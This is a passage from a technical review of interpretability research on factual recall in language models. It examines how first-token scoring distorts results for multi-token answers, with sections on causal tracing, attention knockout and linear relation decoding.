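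First-token scoring counts a wrong answer as correct when the model gets the first token right but finishes with the wrong name. On the English benchmarks, an average of 7.4% of errors began with the correct first token. Llama-3.1 8B answered 37.8% of the multi-token questions incorrectly, so at that average rate, first-token scoring would wrongly mark nearly 3% of all the multi-token questions as correct. It can also reject a correct answer, such as "America" when the listed answer is "United States".

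An overestimate of 3 points would be tolerable in many studies, but it would be far larger where the first token barely narrows down the answer. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into digits, so every year from 1000 to 1999 begins with the same token. In KAMEL, OPT-13B's answers for years of birth were off by 59 years on average. If a model with a digit-by-digit tokenizer made the same errors, first-token scoring would count most of its answers as correct. Scripts with one-character tokens have a milder form of this problem. With Qwen's tokenizer, the first token is a single character in 94% of the Korean answers.

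A model can also fail by writing past the end of the correct answer. In a separate analysis that included one-token answers, accuracy reached only 86–93%, although the cue supplied the complete answer. Llama-3.1 8B continued "Colorado" to "Colorado River" and "Cow" to "Cowpox". Both would count as correct in a study that scores only the next token. The single-token filter does not prevent this error, because it limits the length of the correct answer but not what the model writes after it.

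### Accuracy by answer length in newer models

Sok and colleagues chart accuracy by answer length for all 16 models and report scores in tables for all questions and for those with multi-token answers. The scores for one-token answers can be calculated by subtraction, using the sizes of the three public test sets (7,993, 3,610 and 2,032 questions). The results below are for the largest model in each family, without the cue. Because the published percentages are rounded, the one-token figures could be off by one or two points.

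| Benchmark | Gemma-3 27B: one token / several | Llama-3.1 70B: one token / several | Qwen-2.5 72B: one token / several |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% / 83% | 91% / 91% | 89% / 83% |
| NQ-Open | 54% / 44% | 55% / 54% | 56% / 45% |
| WebQuestions | 62% / 49% | 67% / 53% | 64% / 50% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so even these figures do not describe the strongest current systems. The relative gap between short and long answers is still much smaller than for multilingual BERT, which scored four times as high on short English answers as on long ones. For Llama-3.1 70B, answer length makes almost no difference on two of the three benchmarks.

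Some of the remaining gap may come from grading. An author checked 200 of the grader's decisions on multi-token answers from MKQA and found 14 errors, 13 of which were correct answers marked wrong. In five of those 13, the model gave only the year and the listed answer was a full date. This kind of grading error mainly lowers the scores for longer answers. The questions with short and long answers also differ in subject and in how common the names are, so the table does not isolate the effect of length.

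Keeping only the one-token answers from all three benchmarks would overstate accuracy by about 5 points for Llama-3.1 70B, 10 for Gemma-3 27B and 11 for Qwen-2.5 72B. Part of this error would come from a change in the mix of questions, because one-token answers are most common in TriviaQA, the easiest of the three.

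## Whether the layers found to store facts are the same for longer answers

A model that recalls facts with short and long answers about equally well could still recall them in different ways. The best-known claims about where models store facts come from experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in which nearly all the answers were one token long. The researchers used causal tracing and attention knockout, and with both methods they measured the probability of a single token.

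Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention lets a position in the text take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, often called an MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their output to the position's internal state, which is a list of numbers. The model predicts the next token from the final state at the last position.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which compares three kinds of run on the same prompt. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

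1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one state with its saved value and let the model continue from there.

The effect of a state is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle" compared with the corrupted run. The researchers repeat this for every layer and position, with ten noise samples.

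In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct token's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but Meng and colleagues expected this because the model makes its prediction there.

They then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. The method therefore identified a band of layers rather than a single layer.

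In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers mostly kept it. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

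### Attention knockout

To trace how information moves through the model, Geva and colleagues stopped the prompt's last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the token the model had originally predicted.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced this probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

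With some further experiments, these results led Geva and colleagues to describe recall in three stages:

- Early feed-forward layers add many related facts to the state at the subject's last token. This is known as subject enrichment.
- Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
- Attention in the upper layers extracts the answer from the enriched subject. The researchers observed this in about 70% of predictions.

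Both studies single out the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues place more of the work in the lower feed-forward layers and in attention.

### Measuring a three-token answer

Neither method requires a one-token answer. For New York City, a researcher could append "New York" to the prompt and read three probabilities in one run: "New" at the end of the original prompt, "York" at the position of "New", and "City" at the position of "York". Their product is the probability of the full name. The table shows an invented example of how restoring one state might change these probabilities.

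| | Probability in the corrupted run | Probability in the restored run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| "York" after "New" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| "City" after "New York" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| Full name | 0.009 | 0.072 | 8 |

Restoring the state multiplies the probability of "New" by 4 and that of the full name by 8. But Meng and colleagues measure effects in percentage points, and in those units "New" gains 15 and the full name only 6.3. Longer names would therefore seem to depend less on the state, even though this one depends on it more. To compare short and long answers, researchers need to use ratios or divide each effect by the probability that the noise removed.

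The ratios also show which part of the name an effect comes from, since the ratio for the full name is the product of the other three. In this example, most of the effect comes from the first token, so first-token scoring would miss only part of it.

Attention knockout already uses relative changes, but it needs a different adjustment. The model predicts "York" and "City" from positions after the prompt, and these positions can attend to the subject directly. Blocking only the prompt's last position from attending to the subject doesn't prevent this. Blocking each position in turn would show whether the model attends to the subject again for every part of the name or continues from "New" without it.

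### When short and long answers become readable

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* makes the most direct comparison of short and long answers. It uses TunedLens rather than either method. TunedLens translates the state at each layer into a prediction of the next token, using a separate learned conversion for each layer that is trained so its predictions resemble the model's final output. This gives more reliable results for early layers than applying the model's own output step to them directly.

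The facts came from MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts built to test model editing. The researchers grouped them by whether the answer had one, two or three tokens and kept only correct predictions. For each answer token, they recorded the earliest layer at which it rose above a given rank among all tokens in the vocabulary. They plotted several ranks, and the layers they report seem to be those at which the token first ranked highest.

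One-token answers first appeared around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer appeared around layer 25 in both models, which have 32 layers each. Later tokens of an answer appeared in earlier layers. In Pythia, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer appeared around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

The table gives the number of prompts behind these averages.

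| Token measured | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 1,397 | 1,868 |
| Two-token answer, first token | 353 | 1,086 |
| Two-token answer, second token | 2,085 | 2,378 |
| Three-token answer, first token | 409 | 353 |
| Three-token answer, second token | 846 | 756 |
| Three-token answer, third token | 924 | 724 |

If the filter had required the full answer to be correct, the counts for the first and second tokens of two-token answers would be equal. The filter evidently checked each token separately, probably after the model was given the correct tokens before it. In Pythia, at most 353 of the 2,085 second-token prompts can also have had a correct first token, so for at least 83% of them the model completed a name that it could not have started on its own. The early appearance of second tokens is therefore mostly evidence about completing names and provides little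 evidence about recalling facts.

Comparing one-token answers with the first tokens of longer ones is fairer, because in both cases the model had to find the start of the answer itself. But the longer answers were filtered more heavily, since Pythia produced the right first token for at most 17% of the two-token facts, and Llama 3 for at most 46%. If the facts that a model gets wrong would also appear in later layers, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

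### Possible reasons for the gap

The paper's own data give reasons to doubt its suggestion that longer answers are harder because the model has to anticipate the later tokens while it chooses the first.

In an appendix, they repeated the analysis for wrong answers. They used Gemini 2.5 to find outputs that stated a wrong fact, such as New York as the capital of the United States, and to mark where each wrong answer ended. Among these, answers of several tokens no longer surfaced later than one-token answers. A model has to anticipate "York" whether New York is right or wrong, so if anticipation alone caused the gap, wrong answers should have shown it too. They attribute this result to wrong facts taking less effort to recall, but they did not test that explanation.

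Token frequency is another possible explanation. At Pythia's first layer, over 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the vocabulary, such as "the" and "and". Words like these reached the top rank around layer 5, while nouns and verbs reached it around layer 20. The layer at which a token reaches the top rank therefore depends partly on how common the token is. One-token answers are common words, while a longer name may begin with a rare fragment or a very common word like "New", so frequency need not always favour short answers. The vocabulary had already been sorted into four frequency bands for another analysis, so comparing first tokens within each band would be a simple check.

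Frequency could also explain why the gap disappears for wrong answers. When a model fails to recall a fact, it tends to output a common name instead, and common names may be easy to produce whether they have one token or three.

The mix of relations could also matter, because one-token answers are often countries or languages, while longer ones include more people and organisations. In the study's multiple-choice tests, the valid options reached the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came later. For a relation with few possible answers, all the likely countries might also rise early, which would put the correct one near the top before the model had recalled anything about the subject. The study does not compare short and long answers within the same relation.

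The mix of relations explains the results for wrong answers less well. If that mix were the cause, wrong countries should also appear earlier than wrong people, unless the wrong answers came from a different set of relations.

### Where an answer is readable and where it is stored

Finding an answer's first token only in late layers would not show that the model stores longer answers there. TunedLens was reading the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the answer, while Meng and colleagues located the recall of facts at the subject, several words earlier. The model could retrieve a fact at the subject in an early layer and move it to the end of the prompt in a much later one.

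Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early a model can stop processing the subject. They copied the subject's state at one layer into all higher layers, so that the model could not process the subject any further. The earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer was, on average, layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B.

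In the closely related Llama 3 8B, one-token answers became readable at the end of the prompt only around layer 20, about 15 layers after the model had finished processing the subject. The first token of a longer answer takes another five layers to become readable, but that delay could arise entirely after those early layers, so the fact might still be stored in the same place as for a one-token answer.

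Hochman and colleagues used only facts with one-token answers, 2,000 for each model, all of which the model predicted correctly. Their test looks for the earliest sufficient layer. With longer answers, it could only give the same layer or a later one, because any layer that is sufficient for the full name is also sufficient for its first token. Experiments would have to show how much later the layer is, if at all.

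They also looked for the smallest set of layers that the model needs to process the subject. They let the subject's state pass through only some of the layers and gave the rest the states of a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. If the model still answered "German" when asked for Merkel's mother tongue, it did not need the layers they had left out.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
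|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps needed, counting the input | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts for which the model could skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second, different set of layers that also worked | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the second set | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts therefore had no single location, even when the answer was one token long. The second sets of layers may be backups that the model does not normally use, but Hochman and colleagues say they cannot tell. They also tried only some combinations of layers, so many more may work.

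This redundancy makes it harder to compare results for short and long answers. If tracing found a later peak for longer answers, the model might store those answers in later layers, or it might have the same routes for short and long answers but use a deeper one more often for long ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locations vary from fact to fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Editing methods based on Meng and colleagues' work change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing located many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The average can peak in the middle layers even when many individual facts peak elsewhere, so a comparison of short and long answers should look at the whole distribution.

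Hase and colleagues also found that editing does not work best in the layer where tracing locates a fact. At layer 6, the tracing effect had a slight negative correlation with edit success (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Successfully editing three-token answers in the usual layers would therefore not show that the model stores them there.

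### How the mix of facts changes the result

The mix of recall, shortcuts and guesses in a sample also affects where facts seem to be stored. Of the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, Saynova and colleagues flagged 703 (58%) as possible shortcuts, too obscure for the model to remember, or both. Another 478 look like genuine recall, and the rest seem to have no popularity data.

Saynova and colleagues built PrISM, which has a separate set for each kind of prediction and covers seven relations, mostly about places. They counted an answer as exact recall if it was correct, appeared among the model's top three predictions for at least five phrasings of the question, concerned a well-known subject and passed their filters for shortcuts. They counted an answer as a guess if it appeared for only one phrasing. For shortcuts, they invented names such as "Ha Songmin", whose nationality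 a model can infer only from the sound. They also included ordinary sentences that state no fact, for comparison.

| Kind of prediction | What causal tracing shows in GPT-2 XL | Drop when the subject is blocked | Drop when early relation words are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Clear peak in middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token | 80% | About 15% |
| Guess | Late layers at the last position matter most | 40% | 50% |
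| Shortcut | No position stands out | Almost none | 20% |
| Ordinary sentence | Late layers at the last position matter most | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall clearly shows the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported. The average over a sample with about a third each of exact recall, shortcuts and guesses also showed the pattern, which hid the fact that the shortcuts and guesses did not show it separately.

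The figures for blocking the subject show roughly how much the mix can matter. If half the facts are exact recall, a quarter are guesses and a quarter are shortcuts, the average drop is 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 0 = 50%. With 80% exact recall and 10% of each of the others, it is 68%. The peaks fall in somewhat different layers, so a real average would not match these numbers exactly. Still, two samples could differ by 18 points even if the model handles short and long answers the same way.

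A one-token filter probably increases the share of correct answers that come from shortcuts, because it keeps many countries and large cities, which a model can often guess from a person's name or the wording of a prompt. A model is less likely to guess a village correctly, so correct answers with longer names might come from exact recall more often and depend more on the subject.

Low confidence might push the result the other way. Saynova and colleagues found that the last position had a larger effect when they traced the predictions the model gave the lowest probabilities. If models are less sure of the first token of a longer name, tracing could show a larger effect at the end of the prompt even for facts the model does recall. The two influences could partly cancel out, which is a good reason to control for both.

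PrISM may already contain the data for a better comparison. Its facts come from LAMA, so their objects are single tokens for BERT, but Llama 2's tokenizer splits some of them into several tokens. For Llama 2, Saynova and colleagues therefore accepted a prediction that matched the start of the answer, such as "Phil" for Philadelphia or "Constantin" for Constantinople. The exact-recall set for Llama 2 7B has 580 different facts. Researchers could separate the answers that are split from those that are kept whole and repeat the tracing on each group. The GPT-2 XL set is less useful because it has only 191 different facts, and GPT-2's tokenizer probably splits few of the answers.

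### Differences between model families

The location of facts can also differ between models when the answers are short. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact facts that the model predicted correctly. Causal tracing pointed to early feed-forward layers in most GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects.

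A second test, which Meng and colleagues had also used, seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored a state but kept either the attention or the feed-forward output at its corrupted value. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting the most important attention layer reduced the effect of restoring the state by 8%, while corrupting the most important feed-forward layer reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues think this test understates the role of attention, because information blocked in one attention layer can travel through another.

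They then set the attention or feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the subject's last token, and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention outputs greatly reduced this number in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is not consistent within model families. Together, the three tests support the view that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2, but they do not show that feed-forward layers matter little in Qwen.

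A study of answer length therefore needs to compare short and long answers within one model. Comparing GPT-2 on short answers with Qwen on long ones would confuse the effect of length with differences between the models. Choe and colleagues explore whether the way subjects are tokenized could explain the contrast between models, but they do not compare objects of different lengths. Their count of related tokens also leaves out word fragments, as Geva and colleagues' count did.

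### Tracing longer outputs

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, came closer to tracing long answers. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only lists in which all three names were correct and complete. Llama 3 gave such lists for an average of 122 of 168 countries, 276 of 2,077 artists and 1,235 of 8,790 actors. "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the dataset had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

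Most film titles have several tokens, so this sample contains many answers that a one-token filter would drop. When Yan and Jia added noise to the subject and restored parts of the model, they found large effects in early feed-forward layers at the subject and in middle attention layers at the end of the prompt. These effects resemble the older results for one-token answers. Late feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects. The patterns were similar for cities, songs and films.

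Yan and Jia selected answers by their full names, but when they measured how the model's layers raise or lower an answer's score, they scored only the first token of the name. Their tracing prompts also ended just before that token. Their results are therefore good evidence that the usual layers help start a longer name, but they don't show how the model completes it.

Yan and Jia did find one difference between the datasets. Attention clearly raised the scores of the correct answers for cities, but not for songs or films. The reason could be answer length, or it could be fame, since a country's main cities are better known than most songs. First-token scoring may also make the results harder to interpret, because many titles begin with "The", and a higher score for "The" does not show which film the model is about to name. Yan and Jia found that models first promote all the possible answers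 and then suppress those already listed. If a listed film and the next one both begin with "The", the model has to suppress and promote the same token, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, studied practical questions from three reasoning datasets. They traced individual tokens back through the model and decoded its intermediate representations. They describe three phases. The model first adds information about the subject and spreads it to other positions, then retrieves and ranks possible objects, and finally combines the results into a conclusion. The first two phases are similar to subject enrichment and extraction.

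In their analysis, models usually had the relevant knowledge but often chose the wrong candidate while ranking. Adjusting the parts responsible improved accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used for the adjustment. A longer ranking phase could make the first token of a long name appear in a later layer, even if the fact is stored no later. But tracing tokens one at a time does not measure how much a layer contributes to a full name.

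The table lists the answer rules of the other studies that followed Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues.

| Study | Facts used | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly | Probability of the correct object |
| Saynova and colleagues | LAMA facts and invented subjects; the start of a name is enough for Llama 2 | Probability of the predicted next token |
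| Choe and colleagues | CounterFact facts predicted correctly, with no separate length rule | Probability of the correct token; related words among the top 50 tokens |
| Hochman and colleagues | CounterFact facts with one-token objects | Whether the model still predicts the correct token |
| Yan and Jia | Lists of three correct full names | Scores of each name's first token; change in the probability of the next answer |

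### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies causal tracing or attention knockout to the probability of a whole multi-token answer. Fierro and colleagues' multilingual study and Niwa and colleagues' study of dated facts check full names, but they measure most or all of their interventions by the effect on the first token. It appears that no one has tested whether a model recalls all of a long name through the same layers as a short one.

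Testing longer answers doesn't take much more computation. For a ten-token prompt, GPT-2 XL has 480 states to restore, one for each of its 48 layers at each position. Restoring each state under ten samples of noise takes 4,800 runs per fact. Scoring a three-token answer adds two tokens to each run but no extra runs. Also restoring the states at those two tokens adds 960 runs, or 20%.

Llama 2 7B would be a good model to start with because of the PrISM data. A researcher could compare single-token answers with answers split into several tokens within each relation, matching them on how common the name is and the model's confidence in the first token. The researcher should measure effects separately for the first token, the later tokens and the full name, both for each fact and on average.

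If the first tokens of short and long answers depend on the same layers, the older findings would extend at least to the start of a longer name. Testing the later tokens would then show whether the findings extend to the rest of it. If the subject still affects the choice of "York" after "New", and that effect comes from other layers, studies that test only the first token have missed part of how the model recalls the name.

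## Whether linear relation decoding holds for longer answers

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that for many relations, a linear formula gives nearly the same answers as the full model. The formula works well for capitals but hardly ever for fathers or company CEOs. A single-token filter removes most answers that are people's names, so a study that used one could easily overestimate how often the formula works.

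### The formula and how to test it

Hernandez and colleagues start from the model's internal state at the subject's last token, which they call **s**. From it they predict **o**, the last-layer state from which the model picks the first token of the answer. Their formula, a linear relational embedding (LRE), is

LRE(**s**) = β*W***s** + *b*

Here *W* is a matrix, *b* is a fixed list of numbers and β is a single number. Each relation has its own *W* and *b*. If the formula fits, the *W* and *b* that map France to Paris also map Japan to Tokyo.

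The researchers do not train *W*. They calculate it from the model itself:

1. They choose eight facts with the same relation. For each one, they write a prompt that gives the other seven as solved examples and then asks about the eighth.
2. They measure how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
3. The average of the eight Jacobians is *W*.
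4. For each example, they subtract the Jacobian times **s** from **o**. The average of the eight remainders is *b*.

The result is a straight-line approximation of what the model does between the two states. Its slope is too shallow, which the researchers attribute to how the model rescales its states. They correct for this by multiplying the slope by β, which is 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

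Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model give the same most likely next token. Causality tests the formula in reverse. To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers calculate the change in **s** that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar":

Δ**s** = *W*†(**o**′ − **o**)

Here **o**′ is the state for "guitar" and *W*† is an approximate inverse of *W*. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. Both tests use only the first token of the answer.

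### Which relations fit the formula

Of the dataset's 47 relations, 26 are factual and the others cover common sense, word forms and social biases. GPT-J answered 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples correctly, and the tests use only those. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched, so GPT-J could be marked correct on a father's name by getting only his first name right. Even so, it was marked correct on only 21% of fathers and 18% of mothers, compared with 78% of native languages.

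The table gives GPT-J's results for nine of the factual relations. The fourth column is the number of different first tokens divided by the number of different answers.

| What the question asks for | Facts GPT-J got right | Different answers | First tokens per answer | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city of a country | 16 | 24 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Capital of a country | 16 | 24 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
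| University a person attended | 41 | 69 | 53.6% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Country of a landmark | 565 | 91 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Maker of a product | 366 | 30 | 100% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Headquarters of a company | 316 | 163 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Mother | 183 | 962 | 39.5% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Father | 206 | 968 | 41.3% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CEO of a company | 90 | 287 | 72.5% | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Nearly half of the 47 relations scored above 0.60. For comparison, the formula matched the model 17% of the time on average when β was set to zero, which makes it give the same answer for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues note that the formula fails most when the answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

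The high scores for capitals and largest cities are based on only 16 countries each, while the low score for fathers is based on about 200 people, many of them much less famous than a country. Relations with low scores may still have some linear structure. For CEOs, the formula agreed with the model only 6% of the time, but edits based on it succeeded 31% of the time.

### What shared first tokens do to the scores

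Hernandez and colleagues describe the percentages in the fourth column as the share of answers with a unique first token, but the true share is lower. They divide the number of distinct first tokens by the number of answers. LLaMA's tokenizer splits years into digits, so all 15 presidential birth years in the dataset start with "1". None of them has a unique first token, but the reported share is 6.7%, or one in 15. Similarly, 968 fathers share 400 first tokens in GPT-J, so fewer than 41.3% of them have a unique first token.

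Shared first tokens can make an LRE look better than it is. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo 3 7B, a newer open model. Of the dataset's 69 universities, 29 have names that begin with "University", and the model gave this word as its next token for 54 of the 91 people. A formula that always answered "University" would score 0.59, the same as the LRE. The LRE may not have given that answer every time, but its score is no evidence that it can distinguish the University of Chicago from the University of Michigan.

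Shared first tokens cannot explain the low scores. A full name can match only if its first token does, so scoring fathers by their full names could not raise the 0.07. However, first-token scoring tests the hardest part of a father's name. His surname is usually the same as the subject's, so a linear formula might recover "Menuhin" for Yehudi Menuhin's father but miss his first name. Scoring each part of the name separately would show whether this happens.

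Years are the extreme case. With LLaMA, a formula that always outputs "1" is perfectly faithful for presidents' birth years, and every election year begins with "1" or "2". Hernandez and colleagues left both relations out of their LLaMA results.

Rohweder and colleagues ran into a similar problem with OLMo 3, whose tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". Both the model and the formula predicted the space, so the score was a perfect 1.000. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. The corrected test still checks only "174", which fits every year from 1740 to 1749.

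### Answer length and the number of possible answers

The formula can also fail on short answers, as it does for company headquarters. The 163 headquarters answers all have different first tokens, so there are no collisions, and most are probably single tokens. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) found that 2,108 of the 2,155 answers in their test set (98%) were single tokens. They counted only answers that GPT-J got right and left out relations in which each answer belongs to only one subject. The low scores for headquarters, product makers and landmarks' countries therefore have little to do with length, and a single-token filter would not have removed these relations.

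The number of possible answers is a better predictor. The averages below use GPT-J's scores for all 26 factual relations.

| Different answers | Relations | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 31 | 17 | 0.59 |
| 44 to 100 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 163 to 968 | 4 | 0.12 |

The four relations in the last row are headquarters, CEOs, mothers and fathers. The last three have people's names as answers, so the effects of answer length and number of answers are hard to separate for them. Headquarters have many different answers, but most are short. The headquarters relation scores higher than the other three, but its score is much closer to theirs than to the average for relations with few answers.

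The formula can still work well when a relation between word forms has many different answers. It scored 0.95 for 76 past tenses and 0.93 for 79 superlatives. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) confirmed this with a larger set of word pairs, such as "society" and "societies". In GPT-J, the formula agreed with the model 95% of the time on 14 relations between word forms and 61% of the time on other relations. Llama-7B gave similar results. Answers could have any number of tokens, but only the top token counted. The paper describes no relations with people's names as answers, so its results do not show whether the formula still fails on those.

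First-token scoring makes some of these successes less impressive. If a tokenizer splits "righteousness" into "righteous" and "ness", a formula that just repeats the subject gets the first token right. Xia and Kalita checked a simpler version of the formula, without *b*, and write that it consistently predicts full forms rather than stems. This is true of plurals, where all 42 top predictions were full forms, but not of nouns ending in "-ness", where 7 were full forms and 35 were stems.

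Prefixed words raise the same problem as universities. The 50 answers in the "un-" relation share only seven first tokens. A constant *b* can supply a shared first token whatever the subject is, which may be why adding *b* helped more with prefixes than with most other word forms.

### How often the model has read the fact

Frequency in the training data is another possible explanation. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often each subject and object from the same dataset appeared together in the training text of GPT-J and two OLMo models. The more often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together on average, the more likely the relation was to have a good LRE. Above a certain frequency, a good LRE was very likely even early in training.

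Rohweder and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in OLMo 3. Across relations, faithfulness correlated with how often the subject and object appear in the same document (0.46) and with how often the object appears at all (0.57). The frequency of the subject hardly mattered.

They also have some evidence from within a single relation, where the type of answer stays the same. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo 3 could correctly name both. The formula gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they added, which appear less often in text. For example, it gave Paris as the capital of both Ivory Coast and Morocco. The sample is small, and first-token scoring affects a few cases. "Delhi" counts as wrong because the listed answer, "New Delhi", begins with "New", while a bare "N" counts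 as correct for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau.

As with accuracy, what looks like an effect of length could be an effect of frequency.

### Formulas for whole names

Chanin and colleagues changed the method to handle longer answers. Their formula predicts the average of the states for all the answer's tokens instead of the state for the first token. They then invert the formula to get a direction for each answer, such as "located in France". To classify a new subject, they choose the answer whose direction best matches the subject's state.

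On Llama 2 7B, this classified 81% of subjects correctly, compared with 74% for a version based on the first token and the final layer. Accuracy improved for both short and long answers. But the new version also reads the answer from an earlier layer, so the improvement may not be due to averaging the tokens. On GPT-J, where almost all the answers are single tokens, accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, and averaging can explain very little of that increase.

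The results show that linear directions can represent some longer answers. Of the 3,326 facts in the Llama 2 test set, 933 had answers of more than one token. But the method needs a training example for every answer, which makes it unsuitable for the relations where the original formula fails most. The dataset has 991 facts about fathers and 968 different fathers, so at most 23 of these facts could be used for testing, and the maximum for CEOs is 11.

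### A comparison that would isolate length

To separate length from the other explanations, a researcher needs short and long answers within the same relation. Headquarters would be a good choice, because the relation has many facts and many answers. Llama 2 7B would suit better than GPT-J because its tokenizer splits more names. The test could work like this:

1. Fit *W* and *b* on a mix of short and long answers, so that the formula does not favour either.
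2. Match the short and long answers on how often they appear with their subjects in a large body of text.
3. For each subject, have the formula choose from a list of the same size, with equal numbers of short and long names that all have different first tokens.
4. For the later tokens of a name, put the correct earlier tokens in the prompt and fit a new formula for the next position. Compare it with a version that gets no information about the subject.

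If the formula chose the correct first token equally often for short and long names, length would explain little of the difference between relations. The last step would show whether the rest of the name also depends linearly on the subject.

The effect of the number of answers needs to be tested separately. A researcher could keep the answers and the formula the same and vary only the length of the list to choose from, for example 24 cities and then 163. The researcher could also use lists of the same length for capitals and headquarters. If the two relations then scored about the same, the number of answers would account for most of the original difference in their scores.

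### Whether the gap persists in newer models

The test on OLMo 3 shows that some of the original failures have shrunk, but not those for parents and CEOs.

| What the question asks for | Faithfulness in GPT-J | Faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest city of a country | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Capital of a country | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Maker of a product | 0.31 | 0.68 |
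| Headquarters of a company | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Mother | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Father | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| CEO of a company | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. Rohweder and colleagues chose the best β for each relation instead of one for the whole model, and they chose it on the same subjects they used for scoring. This could explain part of the improvement for landmarks, products and headquarters, but parents and CEOs did not improve even though β was chosen the same way. The researchers also kept facts that the model gets wrong, so the scores for parents probably include many guesses. As in the original study, they allowed answers of any length but scored only the first token.

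They mainly wanted to predict a relation's faithfulness without using the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used Jacobians to estimate which tokens the subject's state makes more likely. They then checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked among those tokens. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The formula therefore seems to work best when the model readily associates the answer with the subject.

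This could explain some of the low scores for parents, because few people are known for who their father is. When the model wrote freely, it mentioned the country in 96% of texts about a city and the father in 11% of texts about a person. But fathers, mothers and CEOs scored 26 to 38 percentage points lower than their weak associations predicted. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this gap to the large number of possible answers, but they did not control for answer length, which could also explain it.

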